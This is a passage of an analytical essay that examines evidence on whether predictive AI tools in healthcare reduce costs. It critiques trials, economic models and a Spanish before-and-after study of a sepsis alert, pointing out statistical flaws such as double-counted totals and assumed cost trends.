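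The researchers planned for 160 patients in each group, enough to detect a 35% fall in emergency department visits, the main outcome. They did not choose the trial's size to measure costs. Golas, Nikolova-Simons and colleagues (2021) report in *Predictive analytics and tailored interventions improve clinical outcomes in older adults* that visits were 15% lower in the intervention group, but the difference was not statistically significant (P=0.29). In each group, 37 patients went into hospital at least once.

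Readmissions give some support for a benefit. Within 90 days of an earlier stay, 17 control patients and four intervention patients went back into hospital (P=0.011). That comparison counts patients, so it avoids the problem with the cost analysis. But by 180 days the gap had narrowed to 18 versus 11, so the calls may have delayed some readmissions without preventing them.

The model flagged 39 of the 159 people in the intervention group. The nurse reached 34 of them, and only 11 of those received any follow-up help beyond the nurse's assessments and advice. If the calls caused the whole difference in costs, they saved about $8,500 for each person reached, more than the average intervention patient cost in six months. The calls could have saved that much by keeping a few very sick people out of hospital, but the uneven distribution of costs is a simpler explanation.

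Nikolova-Simons and colleagues also left out the cost of the programme itself. They counted the cost of hospital stays and outpatient visits within the Partners system, but not the software or the nurse's telephone calls. The calls were probably cheap. If each of the 161 assessments cost $100, they would add about $100 per patient in the intervention group. The researchers also valued hospital care at its full cost, including fixed costs, so even a real reduction of $1,820 would have lowered the hospitals' spending by less than that.

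### Health coaching in England

In England, Health Navigator, a company that began in Sweden, tested a longer programme of telephone support. Its trial had the right design to measure savings, but the trial's registration contains no cost results. The registration, ISRCTN's *A telephone-based case management intervention for patients at risk* (2015), describes a plan to randomise 7,000 adults at high risk of an emergency admission in the next six months. The main outcomes were emergency admissions and emergency hospital visits over two years, with total healthcare costs as a secondary outcome. The study ended in 2023, and the registration lists a research summary from that year but no results paper.

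The trial's registration specifies logistic regression, a standard statistical method, for selecting patients, although later accounts call the tool artificial intelligence. The model used a patient's sex, number of diagnoses and recent hospital contacts. Patients in the coaching group received regular calls from a health professional, who helped them set goals, manage their conditions and arrange other services. People with dementia, terminal cancer or severe hearing loss could not take part, so any saving would apply only to patients who can use this coaching.

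The trial recruited far fewer people than planned. Clinical Services Journal's *Mortality halved for older males receiving AI screening combined with personalised coaching* reports 1,767 participants across eight NHS hospital trusts. The headline refers to a subgroup of older men. Among all participants, the difference in deaths was not statistically significant. If costs varied as much as they did in Massachusetts, and two-thirds of the patients received coaching, a trial of this size could reliably detect only a fall in costs of at least about 35%. With 7,000 people, that threshold would have been about 17%.

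NHS Innovation Accelerator, which helps new services spread through the NHS, reports interim trial results of 34% fewer emergency department visits and 24% fewer unplanned admissions, without confidence intervals. Interim results can overstate an effect, especially if organisations publicise them when they look good, so the final figures for the two main outcomes matter more.

Cohen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of a case-management intervention for reducing emergency attendance on primary care*, followed 363 patients at one site, York, for two years, 253 with coaching and 110 without. Both groups had about 46 GP contacts per person a year, including letters, so the coaching did not seem to shift work to GPs. GPs referred coached patients to hospital specialists 26% less often. NHS North East London lists both findings among the evidence for its much larger programme.

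Both findings are less certain than they look. The confidence interval for the control group's GP contacts, 45.2 to 47.0 a year, results from treating about 10,000 contacts as unrelated events. But they came from 110 people, and a patient who sees the GP often in one month will probably do so in the next. The calculation therefore takes too little account of differences between patients, as in the Massachusetts cost analysis. Coached patients aged 80 or over had 33% more GP contacts than control patients in the same age group, but that comparison includes only 36 control patients, so a few frequent visitors or unusually healthy people could change it considerably.

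A similar service in Torbay, in south-west England, shows why a control group matters. Elston, Gradinger and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a targeted telephone-based case management service on activity*, followed 808 people offered coaching after a model classed them as high risk. Only 128 (16%) accepted. Over the next year, emergency department visits fell by 42% among those who accepted, but also by 35% among those who declined.

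After adjustment, visits fell 14% more among people who accepted coaching, with a confidence interval from 37% fewer to 16% more. Visits to minor injury units rose, so some patients may have gone there instead. The people who accepted coaching were seven years younger on average and were not randomly assigned to it. Elston and colleagues conclude that coaching "appears to be effective", which is stronger than their results justify. They measured visits and days in hospital, not costs.

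The Swedish programme on which the English one is based has better evidence. Elston and colleagues describe two large randomised trials in which hospital admissions fell by 15% and 23% among the final year's patients. Emergency visits fell significantly in only one trial, by 7%, and outpatient visits rose by 7% in the other. The Swedish researchers also reported lower healthcare costs, but found that the effect depended on how the coaching was organised. Coaching can therefore reduce admissions in some places, but an English health service can't assume it will save the same amount.

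### The programme in north east London

Health Navigator's programme in north east London is much larger than the English trial. The 2026 abstract *AI for Urgent and Emergency Care in North East London* reports that more than 3,000 patients joined in about 11 months. UCLPartners says the programme grew from three boroughs to all seven in the area.

The selection method has changed since the trial. The new machine-learning models use local records, and NHS North East London's *Tackling unplanned care with personalised health coaching in North East London* describes the target as people likely to have an extended hospital stay in the next six months. Targeting them may make more financial sense, because long stays account for much of the cost. But the models may also select people whose illnesses telephone coaching can do little about, so the trial's results may not apply.

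The interim comparison with matched patients found fewer deaths in the coached group, as well as fewer bed days. A difference in deaths so soon after people join a telephone service is a reason for caution, because it may mean that healthier people were more likely to accept coaching, as younger people were in Torbay. If so, the coached group would have used fewer bed days anyway.

The abstract gives no cost figures. The independent evaluation is due to estimate costs, and its two evaluators are LCP, a health economics consultancy, and THIS Institute, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. THIS Institute's *AI guided clinical coaching in urgent and emergency care* describes a study of matched patients that imitates a randomised trial and will examine admissions, use of healthcare resources and new illnesses.

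To imitate a trial, researchers write down the rules of the trial they would have liked to run, including who could join and when follow-up starts, and apply them to existing records. This prevents some common errors. For example, patients may wait weeks between being flagged and starting coaching. If follow-up starts with coaching for coached patients but earlier for comparison patients, the comparison group includes admissions and deaths from those weeks, while the coached group includes only people who stayed well enough to begin. Starting follow-up at the same point for both groups removes the coached group's advantage.

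With 5,500 coached patients and four matched patients for each, the planned evaluation could detect a fall in costs of about 10% if costs vary as much as they did in Massachusetts. Unmeasured differences between the groups would then be a bigger problem than chance, and a larger sample would not reduce them.

### A saving in Sweden and an association in China

In Sweden, a more thorough response to high risk was followed by lower total costs. *Costs and effects of comprehensive geriatric assessment in primary care* compared 646 older people in an intervention group with 662 controls over two years. This assessment is a structured review of a person's medical, physical, mental and social needs, which staff use to plan care. The intervention group had 17% fewer hospital stays, and their healthcare cost an average of €22,250 per person, compared with €25,245 for the controls.

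After adjustment for age, sex and risk score, the saving was €4,324 per person (confidence interval €686 to €7,962), or 17%, mostly from lower hospital costs. The adjustment raised the estimated saving by almost half, so the result depends partly on how well it accounts for differences between the groups. The interval is wide, and the true saving could be much smaller. Still, this is a direct comparison of total healthcare costs over two years, which neither the English trial nor the London programme has published.

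The Swedish result is stronger evidence for the assessments than for the prediction, because both groups were at high risk. *Self-rated health as a predictor of mortality and healthcare use* (Hansén, Lyth and colleagues, 2025), from a related project, describes a statistical model that selected the 11% of people aged 75 or over with the highest predicted risk of hospital admission. That is a much broader group than the 0.5% whom Welsh practices reviewed, and it probably includes more people whose health can still be improved.

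*AI-assisted hierarchical primary care and health equity among older adults* (Cheng and Jia, 2026) surveyed 420 people aged 60 or over with chronic diseases in Guangdong province, China. Half attended four primary care institutions that used AI, and half attended four similar institutions that did not. After adjustment, the odds of hospitalisation were 37% lower for patients of the institutions with AI (confidence interval 1% to 61%). The study was not randomised and has no cost results.

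With only four institutions in each group, one unusually good clinic could account for much of the difference. An institution counted as using AI if it routinely used at least one of several functions, such as advice on where to seek care, follow-up reminders or risk warnings, so the result does not show whether predicting emergencies had any effect. Cheng and Jia warn against reading the associations as causal. They also interviewed 48 staff members and managers, who reported that older patients with weak digital skills often needed staff help to use the services. Any estimate of savings would have to include the cost of that help.

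## Savings projected by economic models

Few trials of predictive AI have measured costs, and most of those were too small to detect a realistic saving. Most published estimates of how much medical AI could save therefore come from decision models, which simulate the care of hypothetical patients with and without a tool and add up the costs in each case. The Mayo Clinic's figure of $27,858 per QALY came from such a model.

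### How a decision model produces a saving

The simplest economic model is a decision tree. It splits patients by whether they will have an emergency, whether the software flags them, and whether staff prevent an emergency they were warned about. Researchers give each branch a probability and each end point a cost, then calculate the average cost per patient under usual care and with the software. The difference is the projected saving. A Markov model extends the calculation over years by moving patients between states such as "well", "after a stroke" and "dead" at regular intervals.

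Researchers project the savings from a tool that predicts emergencies by multiplying the number of emergencies avoided by the cost of each, then subtracting the cost of the programme. Hospital records can show how many emergencies to expect without the tool, a validation study can show what share of them the software flags, and a price list can give the cost of each. The prevention rate, the share of flagged emergencies that staff prevent, should come from a trial. When no trial exists, researchers have to assume a figure.

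### A projection for cancer care

*Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* (Keller, Schuessler and colleagues, 2025) applied this method at Stanford, using the records of 20,556 people who started chemotherapy or another drug treatment for cancer between 2010 and 2022. Within 180 days, 18.58% of them had an emergency visit or an unplanned hospital stay. The researchers projected what would happen if software flagged high-risk patients and staff followed them up. The cancer centre had not yet deployed the system.

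| Step | Input | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patients starting treatment | | 2,177 |
| Patients who will need acute care | 18.58% | 404 |
| Of those, patients the software flags | 84% | 339 |
| Patients whose acute care staff prevent | 35% | 119 |
| Spending avoided | $17,032 each | $2.02 million |

In the first year, installing the system costs $1 million and the extra staff cost $112,765, which leaves a net saving of $910,000. From the second year, annual maintenance of $200,000 replaces the installation cost, and the net saving rises to $1.71 million a year. Over six years, the net saving totals $9.46 million.

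The paper's abstract gives a much larger six-year figure, $31.11 million, which is the sum of the running totals at the end of each year (0.91 + 2.62 + 4.33 + 6.04 + 7.75 + 9.46). This counts the first year's saving six times, the second year's five times, and so on. The same mistake appears in the claim that 2,499 fewer patients would need acute care over six years, because 119 a year comes to 714. The abstract also describes $9.46 million as the annual saving by the sixth year, which can't be right because all 404 patients who need acute care cost only $6.9 million in total.

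The value of $17,032 for each prevented event is also higher than the researchers' data support. That figure is the average cost of all the care, including cancer drugs, that a patient with an acute event received over 180 days. Patients without an event cost $9,591. Patients would still need the rest of their treatment if an event were prevented, so the data support savings of at most the difference, $7,441. Even that may overstate the effect of the event itself, since people with advanced cancer were more likely to need acute care and may have cost more anyway. But the researchers counted doctors' fees and drugs and left out facility fees, which hospitals charge for beds, nursing and equipment. Those fees can make up much of the bill for a hospital stay, so the true cost of an event could be well above $7,441.

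The assumed prevention rate matters just as much. Keller and colleagues took the 35% from research on how many acute events are preventable. They call it a conservative lower bound, although their introduction cites evidence that "up to 35%" of events are preventable, alongside other estimates of 40% to 67%. In either case, a preventable event is one that good care could have prevented. The model assumes that staff prevent every such event among the patients it flags. With the other inputs unchanged, the six-year result varies as follows:

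| Share of flagged events prevented | Net saving at $17,032 per event | Net saving at $7,441 per event |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$0.9 million | −$1.9 million |
| 10% | $0.8 million | −$1.2 million |
| 17.5% | $3.4 million | about zero |
| 35% | $9.5 million | $2.6 million |
| 67% | $20.6 million | $7.5 million |

If staff prevented half of the preventable events, the programme would roughly break even at the lower cost per event. The paper puts the break-even prevention rate at 27%, but the inputs in its main text give about 8% at $17,032 per event and 18% at $7,441 per event. The published sensitivity analysis may include costs that the main text leaves out.

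A prevention rate of 35% has some support from the Duke radiotherapy trial, in which patients with an extra weekly check-up made about a third fewer acute visits. But the Stanford model assumes less spending per patient. Its software has a specificity of 51%, which means that it wrongly flags 49% of the patients who will not need acute care. That is about 870 patients a year, in addition to the 339 who will need it. The budget covers a quarter of a nurse's post and half of a more senior clinician's, or about $93 for each flagged patient over six months. At Duke, the extra check-ups cost $155 per course of treatment, and most courses last only a few weeks.

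### The Swedish sepsis model

*The Potential Cost and Cost-Effectiveness Impact of Using a Machine Learning Algorithm* (Ericson, Hjelmgren and colleagues, 2022) models the use of NAVOY Sepsis in Swedish intensive care units. The software uses routine measurements to predict sepsis three hours before a patient meets its formal definition. In the model, this warning allows earlier treatment, so fewer patients go into septic shock (a dangerous fall in blood pressure) and patients leave intensive care sooner.

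The paper reports a saving of €76 per intensive care patient. Some accounts quote €1,009, which is only the reduction in the cost of the intensive care stay, before subtracting the cost of the software.

| Item | Change in cost per patient |
|---|---|
| Software | +€1,037 |
| Intensive care stay | −€1,009 |
| Stay on an ordinary ward | −€134 |
| Readmissions | +€8 |
| Long-term effects of sepsis | +€22 |
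| Total | −€76 |

In the model, the average intensive care stay falls from 1.78 to 1.62 days. Across the 36,900 patients a year who enter Swedish intensive care without sepsis, that frees 5,860 intensive care days and saves €2.8 million, or €76 per patient. The model also predicts 356 fewer deaths a year, which would be a much better reason to buy the software than the savings.

The €1,037 charge for the software looks like a mistake that understates the savings from the developer's product. At the assumed price of €90 a day, the software costs €146 for an average stay. Ericson and colleagues divided that by 14.1%, the share of patients who develop sepsis, to get €1,037 per sepsis case, but then charged that amount to every patient. With €146 instead, the projected saving would be about €970 per patient.

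The model's other inputs favour the software more than the evidence does. It assumes a specificity of 85.1% for the software and 78.5% for clinicians, and it adds a day in intensive care for every patient wrongly suspected of sepsis. Fewer false suspicions account for about 0.06 of the 0.16 days saved. But the trial behind the model, published two years later as *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients* (2024), found a specificity of 78% for the software, no better than the model's figure for clinicians. When Ericson and colleagues tested a specificity of 78.5% for the software, it raised costs by €287 per patient. Correcting the software price as well would turn that loss into a saving of about €600.

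Almost all of that €600 depends on how many cases of septic shock the earlier warning prevents. In the model, treating sepsis three hours earlier lowers the share of detected cases that progress to shock from 56.6% to 40%. The 40% figure is an arbitrary assumption, according to the paper. If earlier treatment does not reduce shock and the software is no more specific than clinicians, almost no savings offset the licence fee.

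The 0.16-day reduction in length of stay comes from the model, and the trial could not confirm it. The trial randomised 304 patients in one intensive care unit in Malmö to active alerts or standard care, and the software made silent predictions in the second group. Its main aim was to check how accurate the predictions were, according to a conference abstract by Sjövall and Persson (2022). If stays had a standard deviation of five days (an invented figure), a trial would need about 15,000 patients in each group to detect a 0.16-day difference.

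AlgoDx, the Swedish company that developed the software, paid the Swedish Institute for Health Economics for the analysis. The institute employed the two researchers who designed the model. Two of the paper's other three authors, Joakim Söderberg and Inger Persson, owned shares in AlgoDx. Söderberg had the idea for the study, both supervised the work, and Persson and one other person wrote the trial's conference abstract. The paper discloses these interests. They do not prove that the result is wrong, and the software price suggests that not every input was chosen to favour the company, but they are a good reason for someone else to test the assumption about septic shock.

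### Finding irregular heartbeats in the UK

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Anti-clotting drugs reduce the risk, but many people do not know they have the condition. A UK model by Szymanski and colleagues estimated the effect of using machine learning on routine health records to choose which people aged 65 or over to test. *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* (El Arab and Al Moosa, 2025) reports a projected saving of £80.4 million over three years for the NHS and social services, compared with checking people's pulses when they happen to see a clinician.

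The saving is about £27 million a year, or a little over £2 for each of the roughly 12 million people in the UK aged 65 or over. A small error in the estimated cost of contacting and testing people could eliminate it. The study was a budget impact analysis, which estimates what a payer will spend over a few years but does not measure health gains. Some of the saving in such a model can come from testing fewer people with normal heartbeats, which lowers the cost of screening but does not prevent strokes.

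In another British model from the same review, Hill and colleagues projected the lifetime effects of selecting people aged 50 or over with a machine-learning risk score. They found a cost of £4,847 to £5,544 per QALY gained, which is very good value by NHS standards but means that spending rises. The two models cover different ages and periods and use different comparisons, so their different financial results could both be right.

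### What the reviews found

El Arab and Al Moosa examined 19 economic evaluations of medical AI published between 2020 and 2024. About 79% were decision models, and only four evaluations included indirect costs such as lost working time. Many left out the cost of computer infrastructure, connecting the software to existing systems, or maintaining it. El Arab and Al Moosa conclude that the savings may be overstated.

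Gao, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults*, found 40 evaluations published up to July 2026. Of these, 21 reported that AI saved money, 17 that it was cost-effective, and two reported neither. By comparison, Cohen and colleagues found that fewer than one in five preventive services save money. Part of the difference comes from what the AI does. Most of the tools help with screening or diagnosis, and Gao and colleagues attribute the savings mainly to software taking over or supporting routine human work, such as reading medical images. Such software can save a clinic money without preventing any emergencies.

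Of the 40 evaluations, 34 used models and six used trial data. For 21, Gao and colleagues found no report that anyone had validated the model, for example by comparing its predictions with real outcomes. Among the 32 studies of screening and diagnosis, six based the cost of the AI on resources used in a trial, and about half relied at least partly on assumptions. Three counted the cost as zero. One of these left it out, and the other two treated it as zero because the software was free or its cost seemed negligible.

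The 40 studies nevertheless scored an average of 86 out of 100 for methodological quality. The score mainly reflects sound design, suitable methods and tests of uncertainty, so a careful model can score well even if its prediction is wrong. Two of the evaluations, which concerned injurious falls and emergency hospital stays, used trial data and reported savings. They provide more relevant evidence than the models do. But a trial can also report a saving that its published figures do not support, as the Massachusetts trial of emergency buttons did.

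Data on actual spending are even rarer in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Financial Systems in Healthcare* (Rao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). This review is weak evidence about the whole field because it includes only six studies, and the reviewers could not obtain 34 of the 60 reports they sought. They judged that one of the six studies came close to fully validating its savings. In that study, software at a Turkish hospital laboratory cancelled 45,247 unnecessary tests in 45 days and saved $5,593, or about 12 cents a test.

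A tool can also perform worse in clinical practice than it did in development. The review *Economic, ethical, and regulatory dimensions of artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes most of the economic models as hypothetical and notes that they often assume ideal conditions. It cites software for reading chest X-rays whose F1 score, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell from 0.83 in development to 0.65 in clinical practice. A model that used the first figure would project savings based on better performance than the software achieved in practice.

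### The case for using models

Health services still have to decide whether to buy these tools now or wait for a trial. A trial of screening for irregular heartbeats would need to follow people for decades to measure lifetime costs, and the software would be obsolete long before the trial ended. Gao and colleagues explain that this is why models dominate research on screening, where the benefits arrive years after the test. Models can also combine evidence that no single trial contains, such as Swedish lengths of hospital stay and international death rates.

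Models are also useful before a trial because they show which inputs most affect the result. In the Swedish model, changing the readmission rate from zero to 40% makes little difference, but starting treatment two hours earlier rather than three hours earlier turns the saving into a loss. Ericson and colleagues conclude that future trials should be large enough to measure specificity reliably. Research on whether earlier warnings prevent septic shock would be even more valuable.

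A model's result is easier to defend as a condition than as a forecast. For example, it could be stated as "the programme saves money if it prevents more than 18% of the events it flags". The hospital then knows to measure that percentage in its first year. Managers can also use the model to reject some tools without a trial. If a tool loses money in the model even with perfect predictions and the best plausible treatment, a trial is unlikely to show a saving.

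This defence works only if the model's structure is right. Researchers usually test a model by changing one input at a time, as Keller and colleagues did with the prevention rate. That test cannot detect that the cost of an event includes six months of cancer treatment, or that a total counts the same year six times. El Arab and Al Moosa found that nearly all the evaluations they reviewed tested uncertain inputs, but most neglected uncertainty about the model's structure. Publishing calculations that others can run would help more than testing another range of inputs.

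### Projections for the whole United States

Sahni, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending*, calculated that wider use of AI could cut American health spending by 5% to 10%, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars. This is the most widely quoted national estimate, but it is now mainly of historical interest. They based it on specific uses of the technology available at the time, and expected the savings to be achievable within five years without reducing quality or access. Sahni is a partner at the management consultancy McKinsey.

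The estimate combines all these uses, so it doesn't measure the value of preventing emergencies alone. The share that comes from prevention could be small. Sahni and colleagues put administration at nearly 25% of American health spending. If AI cut that by a fifth, it would save 5% of all health spending, the bottom of their range, without preventing any emergencies. To save the same amount from clinical care alone, AI would have to cut non-administrative spending by almost 7%.

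More recent analyses question whether even the administrative savings will appear. *AI's uncertain cost effects in health care* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, accepts that savings of $360 billion would be valuable but warns that the industry's incentives might prevent them. Kocher, Zhao and Duffy go further in *Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs*, arguing that AI is more likely to raise total costs in the short to medium term, even as it improves access and quality, because most American providers still earn a fee for each service and large hospital groups and insurers face little competition. Like much of the case for large savings, their article is a thought exercise, not a measurement.

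In October 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates medical technology, also concluded that AI will probably make American health care more expensive unless government and industry leaders intervene, as reported in Owens's *AI's rocky road in health care* (2026). The uses that have spread fastest are mostly administrative, such as billing and managing insurance claims. KFF's *The AI Arms Race in Administrative Health Care* (2026), an interview with the institute's director, describes hospitals using AI to bill for more while insurers use it to review and refuse claims. If a hospital's software adds $1 million to its bills and the insurer's software blocks half of that, spending still rises by $500,000, plus the cost of both programs.

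These critiques are mostly about billing and payment, and they do not separately estimate the monetary value of preventing emergencies. KFF's closest evidence on prevention is an earlier assessment by the institute, which found that digital tools for managing diabetes did not lower the total cost of care. WTW, a consultancy that advises employers, adds in *The AI healthcare paradox* (2026) that better prediction could increase the use of care. Its example is cancer screening, which is worth its cost but does not save money.

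Under fee-for-service, hospitals also have more reason to buy software that finds billable services than software that prevents admissions. Investment is therefore likely to go first to the administrative part of any projected national savings, even if preventing emergencies would do more for patients.

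## Why costs can fall after a tool arrives without the tool causing it

A hospital that already uses a predictive tool can avoid many of a model's assumptions by comparing its records from before and after the tool arrived. But this comparison has no randomised control group, so it also captures the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods. Better treatment, new staff, a pandemic or a different mix of patients can all lower costs after a hospital buys software. To estimate how much of a fall in costs the software caused, researchers have to assume what costs would have been without it. That assumption determines most of the result in a recent Spanish study of a sepsis alert.

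### A sepsis alert in Mallorca

Son Llàtzer, a 450-bed hospital in Palma, has had a specialist sepsis protocol since 2006. From 2011, software with fixed rules flagged patients at risk. In March 2019 the hospital introduced BIAlert-Sepsis, a machine-learning system that predicts which patients will develop sepsis in the next 24 hours and alerts clinicians through the electronic record.

*Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* (Giglio, Macias-Fassio and colleagues, 2026) used the hospital's past records to compare 6,168 patients treated under the protocol from January 2011 to March 2019 with 1,871 treated from April 2019 to June 2024. It excluded March 2020 to October 2022 because of the pandemic. The average cost of an admission fell 7.1%, from €26,517 to €24,630. The share of patients who went into intensive care fell from 34.4% to 30.4%.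 Average stays shortened by about a third of a day in intensive care and just over half a day on ordinary wards.

To calculate costs, the researchers multiplied the days each patient spent in each type of bed by the regional payer's 2025 price for that bed. Using a single year's prices removes the effect of inflation, so the fall in cost reflects fewer bed days or a shift to cheaper types of bed.

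After statistical adjustment, Giglio and colleagues estimate a much larger reduction of 26.1%, or 31.1% in a second version of the analysis.

### How a 7% fall became 26%

Adjustment usually corrects for differences between groups of patients, but these two groups were very similar. Their average ages were 65.8 and 65.4, and 8.6% and 8.9% of patients met the criteria for shock. Correcting for such small differences can't turn a 7% fall into a 26% fall.

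The software's estimated effect on costs depends on the adjustment for calendar year. The regression estimates that costs rose by 4.7% a year apart from any effect of the software, which compounds to 38% over the roughly seven years between the midpoints of the two periods. It therefore compares the second period with a cost of about €36,600 per admission, which is an estimate of what the hospital would have spent without the software, not an observed cost.

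The 31.1% estimate depends on the same assumption. It comes from a regression that leaves out intensive care admissions and readmissions, because the software might lower costs partly by preventing them. This is reasonable, but the remaining patient characteristics hardly differ between the periods, so only a rising trend could make the estimate so much larger than the raw fall.

Because the study uses constant prices, a rise of 4.7% a year would mean that each year patients were spending more days in hospital, or more of those days in expensive beds. But Giglio and colleagues also ran an interrupted time series, which fits a line to costs before a change and estimates whether the line jumps or bends afterwards. They found that the average cost was already falling by €129 a quarter (confidence interval €54 to €204) before the software arrived. They attribute this to years of improvement in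 the hospital's sepsis care.

The midpoints of the two periods are roughly 28 quarters apart. If the earlier decline had continued throughout, it would have lowered the average cost by about €3,600, nearly twice the observed fall of €1,887. Even a decline of €54 a quarter, the slowest in the confidence interval, would account for four-fifths of the fall.

| Assumed trend without the software | Expected cost in the second period | Actual cost (€24,630) by comparison |
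|---|---|---|
| No change | €26,517 | 7% lower |
| Falling by €129 a quarter | about €22,900 | 8% higher |
| Rising by 4.7% a year | about €36,600 | 33% lower |

The last row shows a larger fall than the regression's 26% partly because the regression counts the drop in intensive care admissions separately.

Giglio and colleagues report both trends without reconciling them. This kind of regression can't easily separate a trend from the effect of the software, because the two groups of patients are divided by date, before and after April 2019. If it overestimates the growth in costs, it also overestimates the software's effect. Assuming growth one percentage point a year lower would reduce the estimated saving by about five points.

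The falling trend is also an uncertain forecast, because improvements in sepsis care may run out and the pandemic disrupted every hospital. But a study that can show either a large saving or a small loss, depending on the trend used for comparison, provides little evidence that the software saved money.

### What happened at launch and after the pandemic

An interrupted time series gives the clearest evidence when the change happens, because slow improvement is less likely to explain a sudden drop. When BIAlert-Sepsis arrived, the average cost dropped by an estimated €1,550, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of €3,125 to a rise of €24. The software may well have had some immediate effect, but the data are also just consistent with no effect. The hospital had only 11 months of normal operation with the software before the pandemic, so the estimate rests on about four quarterly averages.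 The earlier decline in costs seems to have almost stopped over those months, although the change in trend was not statistically significant.

Costs then jumped by about €5,100 at the start of the pandemic. Afterward, the downward trend steepened by €2,050 a quarter, a highly significant change. Giglio and colleagues consider this consistent with the gradual integration of the software, but acknowledge they cannot separate the software's effect from that of the hospital's return to normal.

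The software is an unlikely explanation for most of that fall. Over the 20 months of data after the pandemic, a change of €2,050 a quarter would lower the average cost of an admission by nearly €14,000, or more than half. Better alerts could hardly do that at a hospital that already had alerts and a sepsis team. The timing doesn't fit well either. The paper's economic model assumes that use of the software reached 60% of its eventual level in the first year and 80% in the second, which the researchers say reflects what happened at Son Llàtzer. Most of the increase in use would therefore have come long before the steep fall in costs.

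A return to normal doesn't fully explain the fall either, because costs fell by more than they had jumped at the start of the pandemic. But the slope comes from about seven quarterly averages, so one or two unusually expensive quarters at the beginning could account for much of it.

### The projected return of 528%

Giglio and colleagues projected the hospital's finances over five years. The software costs €200,000 to install and €100,000 a year to maintain. They assumed it saves €1,801 per patient with sepsis, and their figures imply about 700 such patients a year. After discounting, the projected net benefit is €3.55 million, a 528% return on the money spent.

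The €1,801 is almost the entire cost difference between the two periods. The projection therefore attributes every improvement at the hospital since 2019 to the software, including any that would have happened anyway. The researchers made the projection more cautious by multiplying the saving by 0.85 for the system's accuracy and reducing it further for the years before all clinicians used the alerts. Neither reduction was necessary, because the measured costs already include patients whom the software missed and patients whose doctors ignored it.

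The projection also values savings at the regional payer's daily rates. These are average costs, covering everything from staff to overheads, and Giglio and colleagues call their results an "upper-bound approximation". At these rates, the software breaks even if it causes 16% of the assumed saving, about €290 per patient. If only 16% of the hospital's costs are variable, as in the Chicago study, the software would have to cause all of the assumed saving to break even. The projection also leaves out the time staff spend on alerts, but the old system produced alerts too, so the extra work may be small.

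To test the projection, the researchers ran it 10,000 times with different input values. They report an average return of 541%, with a 95% confidence interval of 537% to 544%. The interval is narrow because it measures only how precisely 10,000 runs estimate their own average. A million runs would make it ten times narrower with no new patient data. The spread of the results is a better guide to the uncertainty. Half of the runs gave a return between 409% and 648%, and about 95% would fall between roughly 180% and 900%.

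Even that range is too narrow, because all the runs are based on the assumption that the software caused the saving. They include different reductions in bed days, but none in which the earlier trend explains the reduction. The researchers' pessimistic scenario is based on the same assumption. It lowers the software's accuracy and slows its adoption, and still gives a return of 310%.

### Why the study had no control hospital

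Giglio and colleagues discuss many of these weaknesses. They describe the fall in costs as an overall improvement to which the software may have contributed, not as an effect of the software alone. They would have preferred to compare Son Llàtzer with a similar hospital without AI over the same years, but they found none with comparable cost data and a fully working sepsis protocol. They considered the before-and-after design the best available.

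Few hospitals have recorded sepsis cases so carefully for so long, which made a good control hospital hard to find, and a poor one could have misled the researchers as badly as having none. They also took sensible steps to rule out other explanations by holding prices constant, leaving the worst of the pandemic out of the main comparison, and checking that the patients in the two periods were similar.

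The control group could also have come from Son Llàtzer itself, which treated people with heart failure, strokes and broken hips during the same pandemic and in the same limited supply of beds. If their stays shortened by a similar amount, the software would be unlikely to have caused the shorter sepsis stays. The comparison would be imperfect, because sepsis care may have improved faster than other care, but it would test whether the whole hospital was discharging patients sooner.

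The researchers also argue against the possibility that intensive care admissions fell because patients who needed intensive care did not get it. They point out that a separate 16-year analysis of the same protocol found no increase in mortality, and that readmissions fell in their own data, though that drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They think earlier treatment probably made some cases milder, so those patients could stay on the ward. But the study did not measure how soon patients received antibiotics, the most direct way to check whether the alerts led to earlier treatment.

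### Changes in who receives the diagnosis

A sepsis alert can also lower the average cost of sepsis by changing which patients count as having it. Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients for sepsis at an average cost of €30,000, and 20 of them die. It then installs an alert that identifies another 25 patients with early or mild sepsis, who cost €10,000 each to treat and all survive. The average cost falls to €26,000 and mortality falls from 20% to 16%.

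Nobody in this example received better care. The 25 extra patients were already in the hospital, perhaps with a diagnosis of pneumonia or a urinary infection, and would have recovered anyway. The hospital's total spending is unchanged, although the average cost per sepsis patient has fallen by 13%. A before-and-after study that includes only patients diagnosed with sepsis would report that the tool had saved money and lives.

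In the Spanish study, patients entered the analysis when staff activated the sepsis protocol. An alert that prompted staff to activate it more readily could have lowered the average cost by adding less expensive cases, but the evidence is mostly against this. Patients with sepsis made up 3.5% of admissions both before and after the software arrived. If the extra cases cost half as much as the others, the number of cases would have had to rise by about 17% to lower the average cost by 7.1%, which would have raised sepsis's share of admissions to about 4.1%. Trained clinicians also assessed and confirmed every suspected case in both periods.

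If severe sepsis became rarer while the alert found more mild cases, the share of patients with sepsis could stay the same while their average cost fell. The mix of patients does seem to have changed, although average organ dysfunction was almost the same in the two periods, at 1.7 and 1.8. The middle half of patients scored from 1 to 2 before the software and from 0 to 3 after it, so the second group seems to have included more patients with no organ dysfunction and more with a lot of it. This change probably did not cause the fall in cost, because organ dysfunction hardly predicted cost in the researchers' regression.

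Researchers can prevent relabelling from creating an apparent saving by counting patients in a way that the alert cannot influence. They could add up the cost of everyone admitted with an infection, or of every hospital admission. The software's effect would then be harder to detect because it would be a smaller part of the total.

### People who would have improved anyway

Comparing the same people before and after they join a programme creates a different problem, called regression to the mean. People selected when a measurement is extreme tend to have a less extreme one later, even without any intervention. A person's health varies from month to month, and programmes to prevent emergencies usually enrol people in a bad month.

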